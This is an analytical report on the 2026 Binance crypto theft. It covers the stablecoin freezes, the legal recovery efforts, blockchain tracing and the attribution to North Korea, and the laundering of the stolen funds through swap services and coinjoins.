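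The $3 billion figure is the least clear. The Korea Times reported that Binance said on 30 October it had "located" about that much and was working with partners to freeze it. Locating coins is easier than freezing them. But on 5 November, two days after publishing the $2.85 billion figure, Binance told Arbitrum's token holders that the industry had frozen more than $3 billion, 品傳媒 reported. The two statements may cover different things. The $2.85 billion figure is the better choice when a dated figure is needed.

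The US government's figures overlap with these, so adding them to Binance's total would count much of the money twice. The government reported more than $2.7 billion frozen on 12 November and more than $2.9 billion on 23 November, but the later total also includes seized or returned coins. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that the same tokens can pass through several of these stages, and that the $1.17 billion in the forfeiture case was already frozen. Whale Alert's *Attacker linked to October Binance hack moves $35.52 million in ETH* (2026) lists $2.6 billion in frozen stablecoins on 26 November, close to what Tether and Circle alone had frozen.

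### Why the frozen share was so much higher than at Bybit

Some weeks after the Bybit theft, companies had frozen about $43 million of the $1.46 billion stolen, or 3%, compared with 45% in the Binance theft. Elliptic also puts the Bybit share at roughly 3%.

The main reason is that the Binance attackers took about $3.15 billion, almost exactly half of the total, in tokens that an issuer could block (USDT, USDC, RLUSD and USD1), while nearly everything stolen from Bybit was ether or tokens that represent ether. Even if every issuer had acted instantly, the frozen share could hardly have gone much above 50%. The other half was in coins without an issuer, and the only freeze of those on TRM Labs' first-night list is Arbitrum's $30 million, or about 1%, which is no better than the first-night result for Bybit.

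The issuers' response made a difference, although Novaknown concludes that it did not. On the first night they froze about $2.46 billion of the $3.15 billion within their reach, or 78%, using Tether's lower total. The other 22% was mostly USDT that the thieves had moved or sold before Tether could block it. The thieves were already accepting bad prices to get rid of stablecoins, and every extra hour would have let them sell more. It is impossible to say how much more, because finding buyers for another $2 billion would have been difficult. Only about half of the stolen funds were in assets that the issuers could freeze, and acting quickly brought the frozen share close to that limit.

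The coins beyond any issuer's reach, mostly bitcoin and ether, stayed with the thieves to move and launder.

### From frozen to recovered

Neither the thief nor the victim can use a frozen token. Brooks (2026) calls Arbitrum's action a recovery in the headline *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, but the coins went to an address from which Binance could not take them. The companies involved are using different methods to return frozen tokens to the victim.

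Tether can use a function in the USDT contract on Ethereum to erase the balance of a blocked address, then create the same number of new tokens for the rightful owner. The number of tokens in circulation and the dollars backing them stay the same. A Tether spokesperson said the company would work directly with Binance to reissue the tokens, in consultation with the authorities, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

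Circle's contract doesn't let it move USDC out of blocked addresses, and US prosecutors told the court that the company "does not have the technical ability to transfer" the frozen tokens. Circle has instead agreed to issue replacement USDC to the US government if the court orders forfeiture. The old tokens would stay on the ledger, so Circle would have to keep them blocked permanently and leave them out of its accounts. Otherwise, the same dollars in reserve would back both the old tokens and their replacements. Marquez expects that Circle's reporting on the old tokens will deserve scrutiny.

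The American case is a civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property rather than a person. Prosecutors obtained a temporary restraining order on 12 November, with the consent of Binance and Circle, and filed the complaint on 23 November in the federal court in Washington. Anyone with a claim to the USDC can now come forward. If the government wins, the tokens go to the United States, and returning them to Binance would require a further step.

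Binance is also suing in Abu Dhabi, where it has its global hub. A court there ordered Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other companies to keep stolen tokens frozen and not to lend, swap or mix them. The 18 do not include Tether, and the court did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Binance needed the order partly because some issuers and exchanges would not release anything without one.

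*Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the order covers assets worth up to $6.5 billion. This figure is the maximum Binance may pursue and doesn't indicate how much it has found. Basis Desk reported at the start of December that the court had allowed six weeks for handing over assets. If that period runs from the hearing on 1 December, it ends in mid-January.

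At Arbitrum the decision belongs to the people who hold ARB. Binance asked them on 5 November to return the coins, and it expected the whole process to take about 49 days:

- a week of discussion on Arbitrum's forum
- a week for a preliminary vote
- two weeks for the binding vote
- about 18 days of waiting periods and messages between the two networks

The council froze the coins in a single evening. In December the vote to give them to Binance passed the minimum turnout of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). On Binance's timetable, the coins could arrive around 24 December.

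Earlier thefts suggest that recovery time depends less on the amount stolen than on whether the funds come back through token issuers or the courts. After thieves took about $280 million from the exchange KuCoin in September 2020, many of the companies behind the stolen tokens replaced them or changed their contracts, and KuCoin said within seven weeks that it had recovered 84%. Bitfinex, robbed in 2016, had to wait for the courts. US agents seized most of its bitcoin in February 2022, and a judge ordered its return in January 2025. Binance could recover its USDT the way KuCoin recovered its tokens. It should get its USDC back faster than Bitfinex got its bitcoin, because nobody has to find a private key and the issuer is cooperating, but a forfeiture case can still take many months.

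It is unclear how much Binance has recovered so far. The Justice Department's $2.9 billion figure covers "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of coins without a breakdown, and Binance's total of 3 November doesn't list returned money separately. Binance has replaced its customers' tokens at its own expense, so anything that comes back will reimburse the company.

### The dispute over who may freeze

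The freezes kept more money from the thieves than was stolen from Bybit. They also showed how much control two private companies, Tether and Circle, have over stablecoins. Weeks and Kharif report that the companies' main stablecoins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation. Either company can block any holder of its coins by sending a transaction.

Critics object most to how unevenly the issuers use this power. Tether has let some stolen tokens pass and held others indefinitely, and some customers told Weeks and Kharif that it had charged them a fee to return tokens. An issuer also has little financial reason to return frozen tokens quickly, because nobody can redeem them and it keeps the interest from investing the dollars behind them. At an illustrative 4% a year, the reserves behind $1.57 billion in tokens would earn about $63 million annually. This incentive is a good argument for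 published deadlines for returning tokens, though it doesn't show that Tether delays returns for the money.

Until recently, Circle generally waited for a court order before freezing tokens, by which time they could be gone. Circle has defended this on rule-of-law grounds. The principle is reasonable, because a company that blocks people on its own judgement is acting as a court without a hearing or an appeal. Tether used a similar defence in 2022, when it declined to block addresses belonging to Tornado Cash, a mixing service under US sanctions, unless law enforcement told it to.

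The Binance theft is a strong case against always waiting for a judge before freezing stolen tokens. Circle blocked 823 million USDC "in coordination with law enforcement", and a court reviewed the matter afterwards. The American restraining order came two weeks after the attack, and if Circle had waited for it, the thieves could have moved the tokens at any time in those two weeks. Freezing tokens before a court review is easier to defend when, as here, the victim is known and the theft is visible on a public ledger than when two people claim the same tokens.

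Both companies pointed to the authorities when asked about the present case. Tether presented its freeze as a way to keep the money out of North Korea's reach. Circle said it continues to coordinate with Binance and law enforcement and doesn't comment on specific legal proceedings. Neither answer addresses the complaint about consistency, because cooperation in the largest theft on record gives victims of smaller thefts little idea of what to expect.

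Smaller victims have also lost one source of help. In 2024 Tether, TRM Labs and the blockchain network Tron set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which froze more than $450 million. The partners quietly disbanded it in late August 2026, two months before the Binance theft, after slow responses and poor coordination, according to *테더·트론 T3 범죄단속반, 4억 5,000만 달러 동결하고도 8월 말 조용히 해체됐다* (채, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

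Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that some of the wallets the issuers targeted did not belong to hackers, and warns that ordinary holders who receive tainted tokens could have their own addresses blocked. Keeping one's own private key protects against the failure of an exchange, but not against such a block.

The same objection applies more strongly to Arbitrum's council, since it took coins out of a wallet instead of just blocking them. Brooks argues that the council's emergency powers raise questions about how decentralised the network is. The council could use the same method on any other wallet on the network. Its defenders can answer that it left the decision about ownership to a public vote. The legal risk is still large enough that Binance has offered unlimited compensation to the Arbitrum Foundation, the software company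 Offchain Labs and the council's members if returning the coins gets them into trouble.

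## Tracing the funds and identifying the thieves

Four days after the theft, investigators knew where about 95% of the money was. On 2 November Elliptic counted $2.85 billion as frozen or seized and another $3.24 billion at addresses linked to the attack, mostly in bitcoin and ether, Radar Digital reported. Price changes and losses on swaps may partly explain the remaining $340 million or so of Elliptic's $6.43 billion total. Locating the coins was not enough to recover them or identify who held them.

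### How investigators follow coins

An investigation starts with the addresses that received coins directly from the victim's wallets. This step is the most certain, since the victim can check each payment against its own records, and it can be very quick. Elliptic labelled the first addresses from the Bybit theft within 18 minutes of the exchange confirming the attack, according to Hacken's *Inside the Hunt for the Bybit Billion*.

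The analyst then follows every transfer out of those addresses to the next ones. Each step is called a hop, and software can repeat it for thousands of addresses. As long as the thieves use new addresses, everything the analyst finds there came from the theft. Stolen coins are harder to trace once they arrive at an address that already holds other coins. An Ethereum address has a single balance of ether, and nothing on the ledger determines which ether leaves first, so analysts have to choose a convention, and different conventions give different answers about where the stolen ether went.

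Analysts also try to group addresses that the same person or company controls. On Bitcoin, one transaction can spend coins from several addresses but needs a valid signature for each, so the same party usually controls them all. The exception is a coinjoin, which many users sign together. On Ethereum and Tron, a transaction normally has one sender, so analysts look for indirect signs. One address may pay the transaction fees for hundreds of new ones, or many addresses may send coins to the same place at the same intervals. The Binance thieves left many such signs. Elliptic saw transfers at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and saw failed operations repeated. By using programs to move the money so quickly, the thieves probably also made their addresses easier to recognise.

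A cross-chain swap interrupts the trail. The thief sends ether to a swap service on Ethereum, and the service pays out bitcoin from its own stock on the Bitcoin blockchain. No coin moves from one blockchain to the other, so the analyst has to find the payout that matches the deposit. Sometimes the deposit includes the payout address. CrimsonVector's *It Started With a Ransom Note* describes a bitcoin deposit from a ransom wallet with the Ethereum address for the payout written in the transaction's data field. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a payout a few minutes later that is worth the deposit minus a fee.

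Finally, the analyst needs to know which addresses belong to exchanges, swap services and mixers. Analytics firms collect this information from court records, customers and their own small test deposits. Once coins enter an exchange, the public ledger is of little use for tracing them, because the exchange pools its customers' coins and the next payment out of the pool may be another customer's. Only the exchange can connect the deposit to a customer.

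For a 2025 investigation, ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, and its partners spent ten months collecting hundreds of addresses and tracing tens of thousands of transactions. They found that about $900 million in ether stolen by North Korean hackers had gone into five Binance accounts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*. Reporters could use public records to trace the funds to the accounts, but the account holders' details were in Binance's files.

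### An example with three hops and a swap

Suppose a thief steals 100 ether when an ether costs $2,000 and a bitcoin costs $80,000. The thief receives the coins at address A and moves them as follows.

| Step | What happens | How much of it is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | A sends 100 ether to B, a new address | All of it |
| Hop 2 | B sends 60 ether to C, which already holds 40 ether of unknown origin | All 60, but C now holds a mixture |
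| Swap, deposit | C sends 50 ether to a swap service | Between 10 and 50 ether |
| Swap, payout | Within ten minutes, the service pays about 1.24 bitcoin to D and about 1.24 bitcoin to E | D's payment may have nothing to do with the theft |
| Hop 3 | D sends its bitcoin to F, a deposit address at an exchange | The same doubt as for D |

The tracing first becomes uncertain when C sends 50 ether on. At least 10 of them must be stolen, because C had only 40 that weren't, but all 50 could be. A common convention assumes that every payment out of C has the same mix of stolen and other coins as C's balance. That balance was 60% stolen, so under this convention, 30 of the 50 ether are treated as stolen.

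The swap makes the trace even less certain. If the payouts to D and E fit the deposit equally well, there is an even chance that the analyst is following the wrong one. The bitcoin at F is worth about $99,000. Taking 60% of that and halving it for the even chance gives an expected $30,000 in stolen money. The true amount is either nothing or somewhere between $20,000 and $99,000. An exchange that froze F on this evidence would have an even chance of freezing an unrelated customer's money. If C's deposit had included D's address as the destination, there would be no doubt about the match, and the estimate would double to about $60,000.

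As the coins move, investigators become unsure who controls them before they become unsure where the coins went. At hop 1, the thief may have moved the coins to another of their own addresses, or may have sold them to a professional launderer who owns B and every later address. Both transfers look identical on the blockchain.

### Elliptic's counts

By 2 November, Elliptic had linked about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains to the stolen funds, with more than 40,000 transactions. By 6 November, it had linked more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains.

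*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Elliptic also said the thieves were moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. This appears to restate the same finding, since 12,000 wallets in about three and a half days is one every 25 seconds. The next 8,000 took about four days, or one every 43 seconds. The thieves may have slowed down, but the count also rises when analysts discover an older address, so neither rate precisely measures how fast the thieves were moving funds to new wallets.

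The number of wallets on each blockchain is a poor guide to where the money was. Tron had about 7,700 of the first 12,000 wallets and some 32,000 of the transactions, which peaked at 1,300 an hour. But the USDT that the attackers took on Tron was only about a tenth of the loss, and most of what they still held was bitcoin and ether, often in addresses with little activity.

Elliptic's figure for the coins still at the attackers' addresses is higher than an earlier one from TRM Labs, which was roughly $2.4 billion when about $2.7 billion was frozen and more than $1.2 billion was unaccounted for. Since the attackers can hardly have gained $800 million in three days, the figures probably differ either because part of the money was passing through swaps on the first night and analysts matched the payouts later, or because the two firms counted different addresses as the attackers'.

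Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, wrote in a post quoted by Greig that about half the money had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. She is probably right about the difficulty, but Elliptic's figures suggest a different reason for it. Analysts could still see most of the coins, but they had no key to move them and no issuer they could ask to freeze them.

### Warning an exchange before a deposit clears

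An exchange can't refuse coins sent to its addresses, but it decides when to add them to the customer's balance. It normally waits some minutes until the network has confirmed the payment, and until then the customer can't trade or withdraw the money. If a warning arrives during this wait, the exchange can hold the coins while its staff investigate.

TRM Labs' Beacon Network, which the firm used on the night of the theft, sends such warnings. An investigator at a member company or a police agency flags an address, and TRM's software then flags the addresses that receive coins from it. When flagged coins reach a member's deposit address, the member gets an automatic alert and can hold the deposit. A small exchange can therefore rely on the thieves' addresses that other members have found.

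Speed is the main difficulty. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig that the thieves' programs start the next phase of laundering as soon as a wallet has funds. Elliptic warned that a wallet can pass a check today and receive stolen coins a few hours later, so "one-off checks and static lists won't catch it". An exchange has to check the sender again at every deposit, using labels that may be only minutes old. But the network helps only where someone can and will hold the money, and several decentralised services said they couldn't block anyone.

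On 13 November TRM Labs added Beacon Concierge, a service that helps verified police agencies trace stolen coins, prepare evidence and send urgent freeze requests to platforms, according to *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto* (Jones, 2026). It could be most useful to victims of smaller thefts, who can no longer turn to the disbanded T3 unit and whose local police often have no blockchain analyst. Victims still have to persuade a police force to take their case.

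### What the FBI's address list added

On 31 October the FBI published a list of addresses that the thieves were using. The list had more than 600 addresses, according to OffSeq's *FBI Flags Over 600 Addresses Tied to North Korea’s Binance Heist* (2026). The FBI asked exchanges, analytics firms, decentralised finance services and blockchain node operators to block transactions "with or derived from" those addresses.

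The FBI's list was out of date almost immediately as a simple blocklist. Its 600 addresses were about 5% of the 12,000 that Elliptic had counted by 2 November, and at one new wallet every 25 seconds, the thieves would have used another 600 in about four hours. The words "derived from" make the list more useful, because a company with tracing software can start at the listed addresses and follow the coins to addresses that didn't exist when the FBI wrote the list. It is much less useful to companies without such software.

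The list also made it legally riskier to accept the coins, because an exchange that takes them from a listed address can no longer plausibly claim it didn't know where they came from. Once officials publish addresses connected to criminals, no legitimate exchange wants their business, for fear of the legal consequences, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The U.S. Cracked a $3.4 Billion Crypto Heist* (2024). The newspaper's example is the $100 million theft from Horizon Bridge in 2022. The FBI published the thieves' addresses the following February, which largely kept them from cashing out through exchanges.

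Naming North Korea added to that risk. American sanctions have covered the Lazarus Group, the best-known name for North Korea's state hackers, since 2019, so an American company that handles the group's money may be breaking sanctions law even if the government hasn't listed the address. The FBI's list is only a request, but the Treasury can remove any doubt by adding an address to its sanctions list, as it did about two weeks after the Ronin theft became public in 2022.

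### The attribution to TraderTraitor

TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor with "high confidence" within about a day, according to Stone's *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (2026). Chainalysis published its own findings on the North Korean link in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) on the morning of 30 October. Kanchwala noted in *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit* (2026) that Binance had not confirmed the attribution that day.

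The FBI followed on 31 October, writing that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It had worked with the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the IRS, the American tax agency. According to the Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026), all three agencies joined in the request to block the addresses.

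Kanchwala describes TraderTraitor as a unit of the Lazarus Group. Security companies have their own names for it, including Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. Each name refers to a set of intrusions that analysts believe the same people carried out. Attributing the Binance theft to TraderTraitor therefore means judging that it is similar enough to those intrusions to be grouped with them. The link between the whole set and the North Korean state depends on evidence from earlier cases.

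In a 2025 statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Elliptic called attribution to North Korea "not an exact science" and said that experts combine blockchain analysis, laundering patterns and intelligence sources. Outsiders can check only some of this evidence.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Anyone with the right software can examine how the thieves moved the coins. Rapid, automated laundering across many blockchains fits what TraderTraitor did after earlier thefts, but other criminals can also automate their laundering.

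North Korea may not be doing the laundering itself. Michael Barnhart, who researches state hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. He said people who think they are watching North Korea move the coins "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". The FBI and Chainalysis, however, describe the TraderTraitor hackers as converting the coins themselves. The ledgers can't show which account is right. If Barnhart is right, the laundering pattern mainly identifies the launderers, and it is good evidence about the thieves only if those launderers have few other clients.

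A better clue is a direct link to an earlier theft. After the Bybit theft, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT showed that some of Bybit's coins had been combined with coins stolen from the exchange Phemex a month before. Anyone could confirm this on the ledger, and whoever combined the coins almost certainly controlled both sets. Investigators can look for the same kind of overlap among the Binance coins, though it would not show whether the common party was the thief or the launderer.

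North Korea's record also makes it the obvious suspect, but some of the statistics are circular. Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of 2026's hack losses to North Korea, Greig reports, but that percentage includes the Binance theft, so it can't also be evidence of who committed it. TRM Labs' figure of 76% for January to April excludes the Binance theft, although two thefts made up nearly all of it. The growing size of North Korea's thefts is more informative. By Chainalysis's count, the average loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, and few other groups have repeatedly stolen hundreds of millions of dollars from well-defended companies.

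### Evidence that depends on Binance or the government

The break-in resembles TraderTraitor's earlier work more closely than the laundering does. Stone says the group usually poses as a recruiter and sends a coding test or an app containing malware, and Binance says the attackers gained access to an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. TRM Labs' evidence that the attackers had compromised the signing infrastructure fits too, because the Bybit thieves also obtained valid signatures without stealing a key. But the FBI had publicly described the recruiter method after the DMM Bitcoin theft, so a competent imitator could have copied it.

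Malware would be harder to imitate, since programmers reuse code they have never published. But Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Binance may still have malware samples from the June and September break-ins or from the 57 other suspected North Korean attempts it stopped this year. Binance says those attempts resemble the successful ones, but outsiders can't verify this.

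The FBI can obtain evidence that nobody else can, such as records from email and hosting companies, seized servers and intelligence from allied governments. According to press accounts of its alert, the FBI gave its conclusion, a list of addresses and a warning about further laundering, but did not explain how it had identified the thieves. Such secrecy is normal, because an explanation would help the hackers avoid the same mistakes next time. But it means that the public has to trust the FBI on the most important part of the attribution.

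TRM Labs, Chainalysis and the FBI are not fully independent sources, because American agencies buy the two firms' software and investigators at all three exchange information. The same problem arises in the Bybit case. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) reports that the FBI later validated Elliptic's early attribution of that theft to North Korea. The FBI's agreement is strong confirmation if it had its own evidence, but much weaker if it relied on the same blockchain data.

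North Korea denies carrying out the theft, as it denied the hack of Sony Pictures in 2014 and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. When American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over both attacks, it replied that no such person existed. Since North Korea would presumably deny the Binance theft whether or not it was guilty, the denial is very weak evidence of innocence. The attribution is very probably right, because the theft fits earlier cases and the FBI has access to evidence, but the evidence made public so far would not prove it to a sceptic.

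### What a court case could add

To win the forfeiture case over the frozen USDC, prosecutors need to connect the tokens to the theft, which they can do from the public ledgers and Binance's records. They can generally win a case like this without proving who the thieves were.

Charging a named person requires much more evidence. The complaint against Park was more than 170 pages long and described the email accounts, internet addresses and malware that the FBI said connected him to several attacks. Outside experts could examine and dispute the argument.

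RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes how North Korea's proceeds can pass through organised crime networks, human couriers and cash. Tracing software can follow the coins to the last address before they are sold. To find the money after it leaves the blockchain, investigators have to rely on bank records, informants and arrests.

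## Swapping and mixing the coins that could not be frozen

To spend the stolen money, the thieves have to sell their coins, and most buyers are wary of coins that anyone can trace back to Binance. In TRM Labs' first count, the thieves still held roughly $2.4 billion, mostly in ether and bitcoin that no issuer could block. They have since been swapping the ether for bitcoin and mixing the bitcoin with other people's. By 27 November they had mixed about $342 million, roughly an eighth of the unfrozen coins at that week's prices.

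### Why ether first and bitcoin afterwards

The thieves turned other tokens into ether because issuers could freeze many of those tokens, according to Elliptic, as cited in EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). On Ethereum, anyone can quickly sell a token for ether without giving a name by using a decentralised exchange, a smart contract that holds a pool of both coins.

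On 17 November the tracking service Lookonchain put the thieves' pool at 602,402 ether, according to EconoTimes' *Lookonchain Flags 74,880 Ether (ETH) Move Within Binance Hacker-Linked Holdings* (2026). The sweep of Binance 14 and the 28,000 ether that followed it account for less than a third of that. Some of the rest came from other hot wallets, but the thieves probably bought much of it with stolen tokens.

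The likely reason for the second swap, from ether to bitcoin, is that the thieves' buyers want bitcoin. Fear of a freeze doesn't explain it, because nobody can freeze ether on Ethereum either. Elliptic expects the thieves to swap the remaining ether for bitcoin, then cash out through exchanges or over-the-counter brokers, who arrange large private trades. The launderers did the same after the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts. Bitcoin also has the largest market of any cryptocurrency, so a big sale moves its price less.

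### What had moved by late November

By 08:00 UTC on 7 November, Elliptic had traced about $175 million in stolen assets that had been converted into roughly 2,300 bitcoin. Only about 88 bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, joint transactions that mix many users' coins. The bitcoin taken directly from Binance had not moved, and neither had most of the ether.

The Binance thieves swapped their ether slowly at first compared with the Bybit launderers, who swapped all 499,000 stolen ether within ten days of that theft. By 20 November, the ether stolen from Binance had lost about a fifth of its dollar value. Swapping it for bitcoin early would have saved the thieves little, because bitcoin fell by about a sixth in the same period.

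The main ether holdings began to move on 17 November, when Lookonchain saw 74,880 ether, worth $136.8 million, move in three hours. *Binance Hacker Moves $594 Million in Stolen Ether in Two Days* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another 137,600 ether moved on 19 November and 197,460 on 20 November. Only part of this went through swap services, and the rest to new wallets.

CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) gives a larger figure of 488,000 ether moved out by 20 November. InsideBitcoins' *Nearly all Binance hack coinjoin laundering runs through one Wasabi Wallet coordinator* (2026) dates all 488,000, worth $860 million, to 17 November alone. The figure is more likely a total for several days, because $860 million works out at $1,762 an ether, closer to the price on 20 November than on 17 November, and the three smaller moves already add up to about 410,000.

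Mixing sped up at the same time. CoinLab reports that the thieves had put at least 2,310 bitcoin through coinjoins since 1 November, about 90% of it in the last four days. The similar figure of 2,300 bitcoin is the amount they had bought by 7 November. InsideBitcoins gives a later mixing total of 3,930 bitcoin from Elliptic's report of 23 November, but wrongly dates it to early November and treats the 2,310 as additional. *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives the latest total, $342 million.

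| Date in November | Total put through coinjoins | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 88 bitcoin | About $7 million |
| 17 | Roughly 600 bitcoin | About $40 million |
| 20 | 2,310 bitcoin | $149 million |
| 23 | 3,930 bitcoin | $247 million |
| 27 | Roughly 5,500 bitcoin | $342 million |

The first dollar value and the bitcoin amounts for 17 and 27 November are conversions at the prices of the time. From about 17 November, the thieves mixed around 500 bitcoin a day. If they swapped everything they still held on 20 November for bitcoin and mixed it at that rate, they would finish around the start of February.

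They still held coins worth about $2.35 billion, Radar Digital reported on 22 November, citing Elliptic, down from Elliptic's figure of $3.24 billion on 2 November. More than half of the decline came from falling prices, and only about $350 million seems to have left the wallets Elliptic was watching.

Elliptic counted at least 65,000 transactions by 7 November and about 90,000 by 25 November, through more than 27,000 wallets and about 55 services, according to 채 (2026), in *바이낸스 탈취금 28억 5,000만 달러 동결에도…코인조인 운영자는 차단을 거부했다*. The daily average had therefore fallen by about four-fifths, even as the largest sums began to move.

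### How a coinjoin weakens the trail

A Bitcoin transaction lists the coins that go in and the coins that come out, but doesn't record which input paid for which output. This rarely matters when one person owns all the inputs. In a coinjoin, the inputs belong to many people, and the software makes many of the outputs the same size so that their amounts don't reveal which inputs they came from.

Suppose ten people each put one bitcoin into a coinjoin and take out one bitcoin at a new address, and one of the ten coins is stolen. An analyst can see the stolen coin go in, but each of the ten outputs has a 10% chance of being the thief's. If each output then goes into its own second coinjoin with nine unrelated coins, there are 100 candidates and each one's chance drops to 1%.

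Bitcoin Magazine explains how to measure this uncertainty in bits, using the board game *Guess Who?*, in which players identify a face by asking yes-or-no questions. One bit is the information in an answer that is equally likely to be yes or no. Finding one face among 24 takes about 4.6 bits. Finding the stolen coin takes 3.3 bits after the first coinjoin and 6.6 after the second. Outside clues, such as an unusual amount, reduce the number of bits needed.

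If the thief owns eight of the ten coins, the analyst still can't tell which two outputs belong to other people, but any output is 80% likely to be stolen, and an exchange has good reason to refuse them all. To lower that figure to 10%, the coinjoin would need 72 bitcoin from other people alongside the thief's eight. By the same ratio, hiding $342 million would take about $3.1 billion of other people's money.

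The real pool is much smaller than that. *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the thief who robbed the exchange Bitget used the same service in November. If nearly all of that thief's bitcoin went there, it amounted to about 2,065 bitcoin over 11 days, roughly 60% of the new bitcoin entering the service. Everyone else therefore put in about 125 bitcoin a day. If that amount stayed the same when the Binance thieves began adding 500 a day, at least four-fifths of the new coins were stolen. This estimate leaves out coins that stay in the service for several rounds, which provide some additional cover.

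Mixing on this scale still makes analysts lose track of which coins belong to which thief, and an exchange that refuses all coins from the pool also turns away innocent users.

A large sum is also harder to sell than a small one, because hundreds of mixed coins arriving at one broker would again suggest a common owner. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the process could take months or years. But the whole theft equals about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, so even a small part would be worth the effort.

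### The dispute over Kruw

Users of the Wasabi Wallet program find each other through a coordinator, a server that groups their coins into a joint transaction and collects the signatures. The coordinator never holds the coins and can't steal them, but it can refuse to admit them. The most popular coordinator belongs to someone who uses the name Kruw. Torpey reports that it handled 99.9% of the tracked volume for this type of coinjoin between 6 November and about 17 November.

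Elliptic says Kruw coordinated nearly all of the mixing of Binance funds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said the operator "refuses to block funds such as these", InsideBitcoins reported. Robinson said the service accepted 4.8 bitcoin on 17 November from two addresses on Elliptic's public blocklist for the theft.

Kruw had not answered the latest criticism when Torpey wrote, and Reuters could not reach him. His known reasons come from an argument in August, after a thief exploited weak keys made by Coldcard hardware wallets and began mixing the stolen bitcoin. "You can't prove you've been robbed," he wrote, because the thief and the rightful owner have the same secret information. This objection is serious in the Coldcard case, because a signature from the key can't show which of the two is asking for help, and a coordinator that believed the wrong person would block the victim.

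The objection is weak in the Binance case. The stolen coins are at the thieves' own addresses, Binance has published an account of the loss, and the FBI has listed some of the addresses, so Kruw wouldn't have to decide between two strangers with the same key.

Others have defended him on grounds of privacy. Peter Todd, a longtime Bitcoin developer, asked critics whether they would also object to encryption if North Korea used it. He argued that anonymity always comes from hiding in a group, and that such groups include criminals. Kristov Atlas, a security engineer, asked how a tool could protect people from spying governments and still be useless to thieves.

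The critics reply that Kruw runs a single server and could exclude known stolen coins at any time, a point the investigator tanuki42 made in August. In November, another investigator, ZachXBT, objected to Kruw celebrating his users' growing share of Bitcoin's block space, 1.6% over one day, while a North Korean group was his largest customer.

The critics are right that blocking is possible. zkSNACKs, the company behind Wasabi, announced in 2022 that its coordinator would reject some coins. What happened next partly supports Kruw's defenders, because after zkSNACKs closed that coordinator in June 2024, Kruw's, which had no such checks, soon became the leading replacement.

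Refusing the coins would probably still hinder a thief with this much money, because a new coordinator would have few honest users and hiding $342 million takes a great many of them. To keep up with the thieves' new addresses, however, Kruw would have to rely on tracing software, which is sometimes wrong, and users who came to avoid surveillance might then leave. But a pool made up mostly of stolen coins probably does not give those users much privacy either.

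### THORChain and other swap services

The thieves have again used THORChain, the cross-chain swap service through which most of the Bybit money passed. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million in stolen crypto had gone through it by late November, though Elliptic warns that some funds may have passed through more than once. Much of the bitcoin from these swaps then went into coinjoins, often within hours, so adding the $600 million to the $342 million would count some money twice.

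THORChain pays out swaps from vaults of coins that its node operators jointly control, so no single operator can make or stop a payment.

THORChain says on its website that it doesn't "censor" transactions or check customers' identities. Its developers and operators have long argued that a service without a central operator can't reject particular swaps. In a video posted on 26 November, co-founder Chad Barraford said that 98% of trading on THORChain served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would go elsewhere if it shut down.

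The claim that THORChain can't act is doubtful. Torpey notes that its operators halted trading earlier in 2026 when a thief took about $10 million from THORChain itself. During the Bybit laundering in February 2025, a few of them voted to stop ether trading, and others quickly reversed the decision. These cases show that the operators can agree on a change when they want one. They don't prove that THORChain could have rejected the Binance coins with its existing software, because halting all trading is different from refusing one customer. Chainflip, a similar service, changed its software after the Bybit theft so that it could turn away suspect deposits, although Faisal reports that some of the Binance ether went through it too.

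Barraford's 98% figure is very unlikely to apply to the weeks after the theft. If the $600 million were only 2% of trading, THORChain would have handled about $30 billion in a month. He may have meant a much longer period.

TRM Labs offers evidence against his stronger point, that criminals would go elsewhere. The firm wrote in the spring that North Korean groups had repeatedly turned to THORChain when most other workable routes were closed to them. If so, the next best route would be slower or more expensive. TRM also estimates that THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees on the Binance funds.

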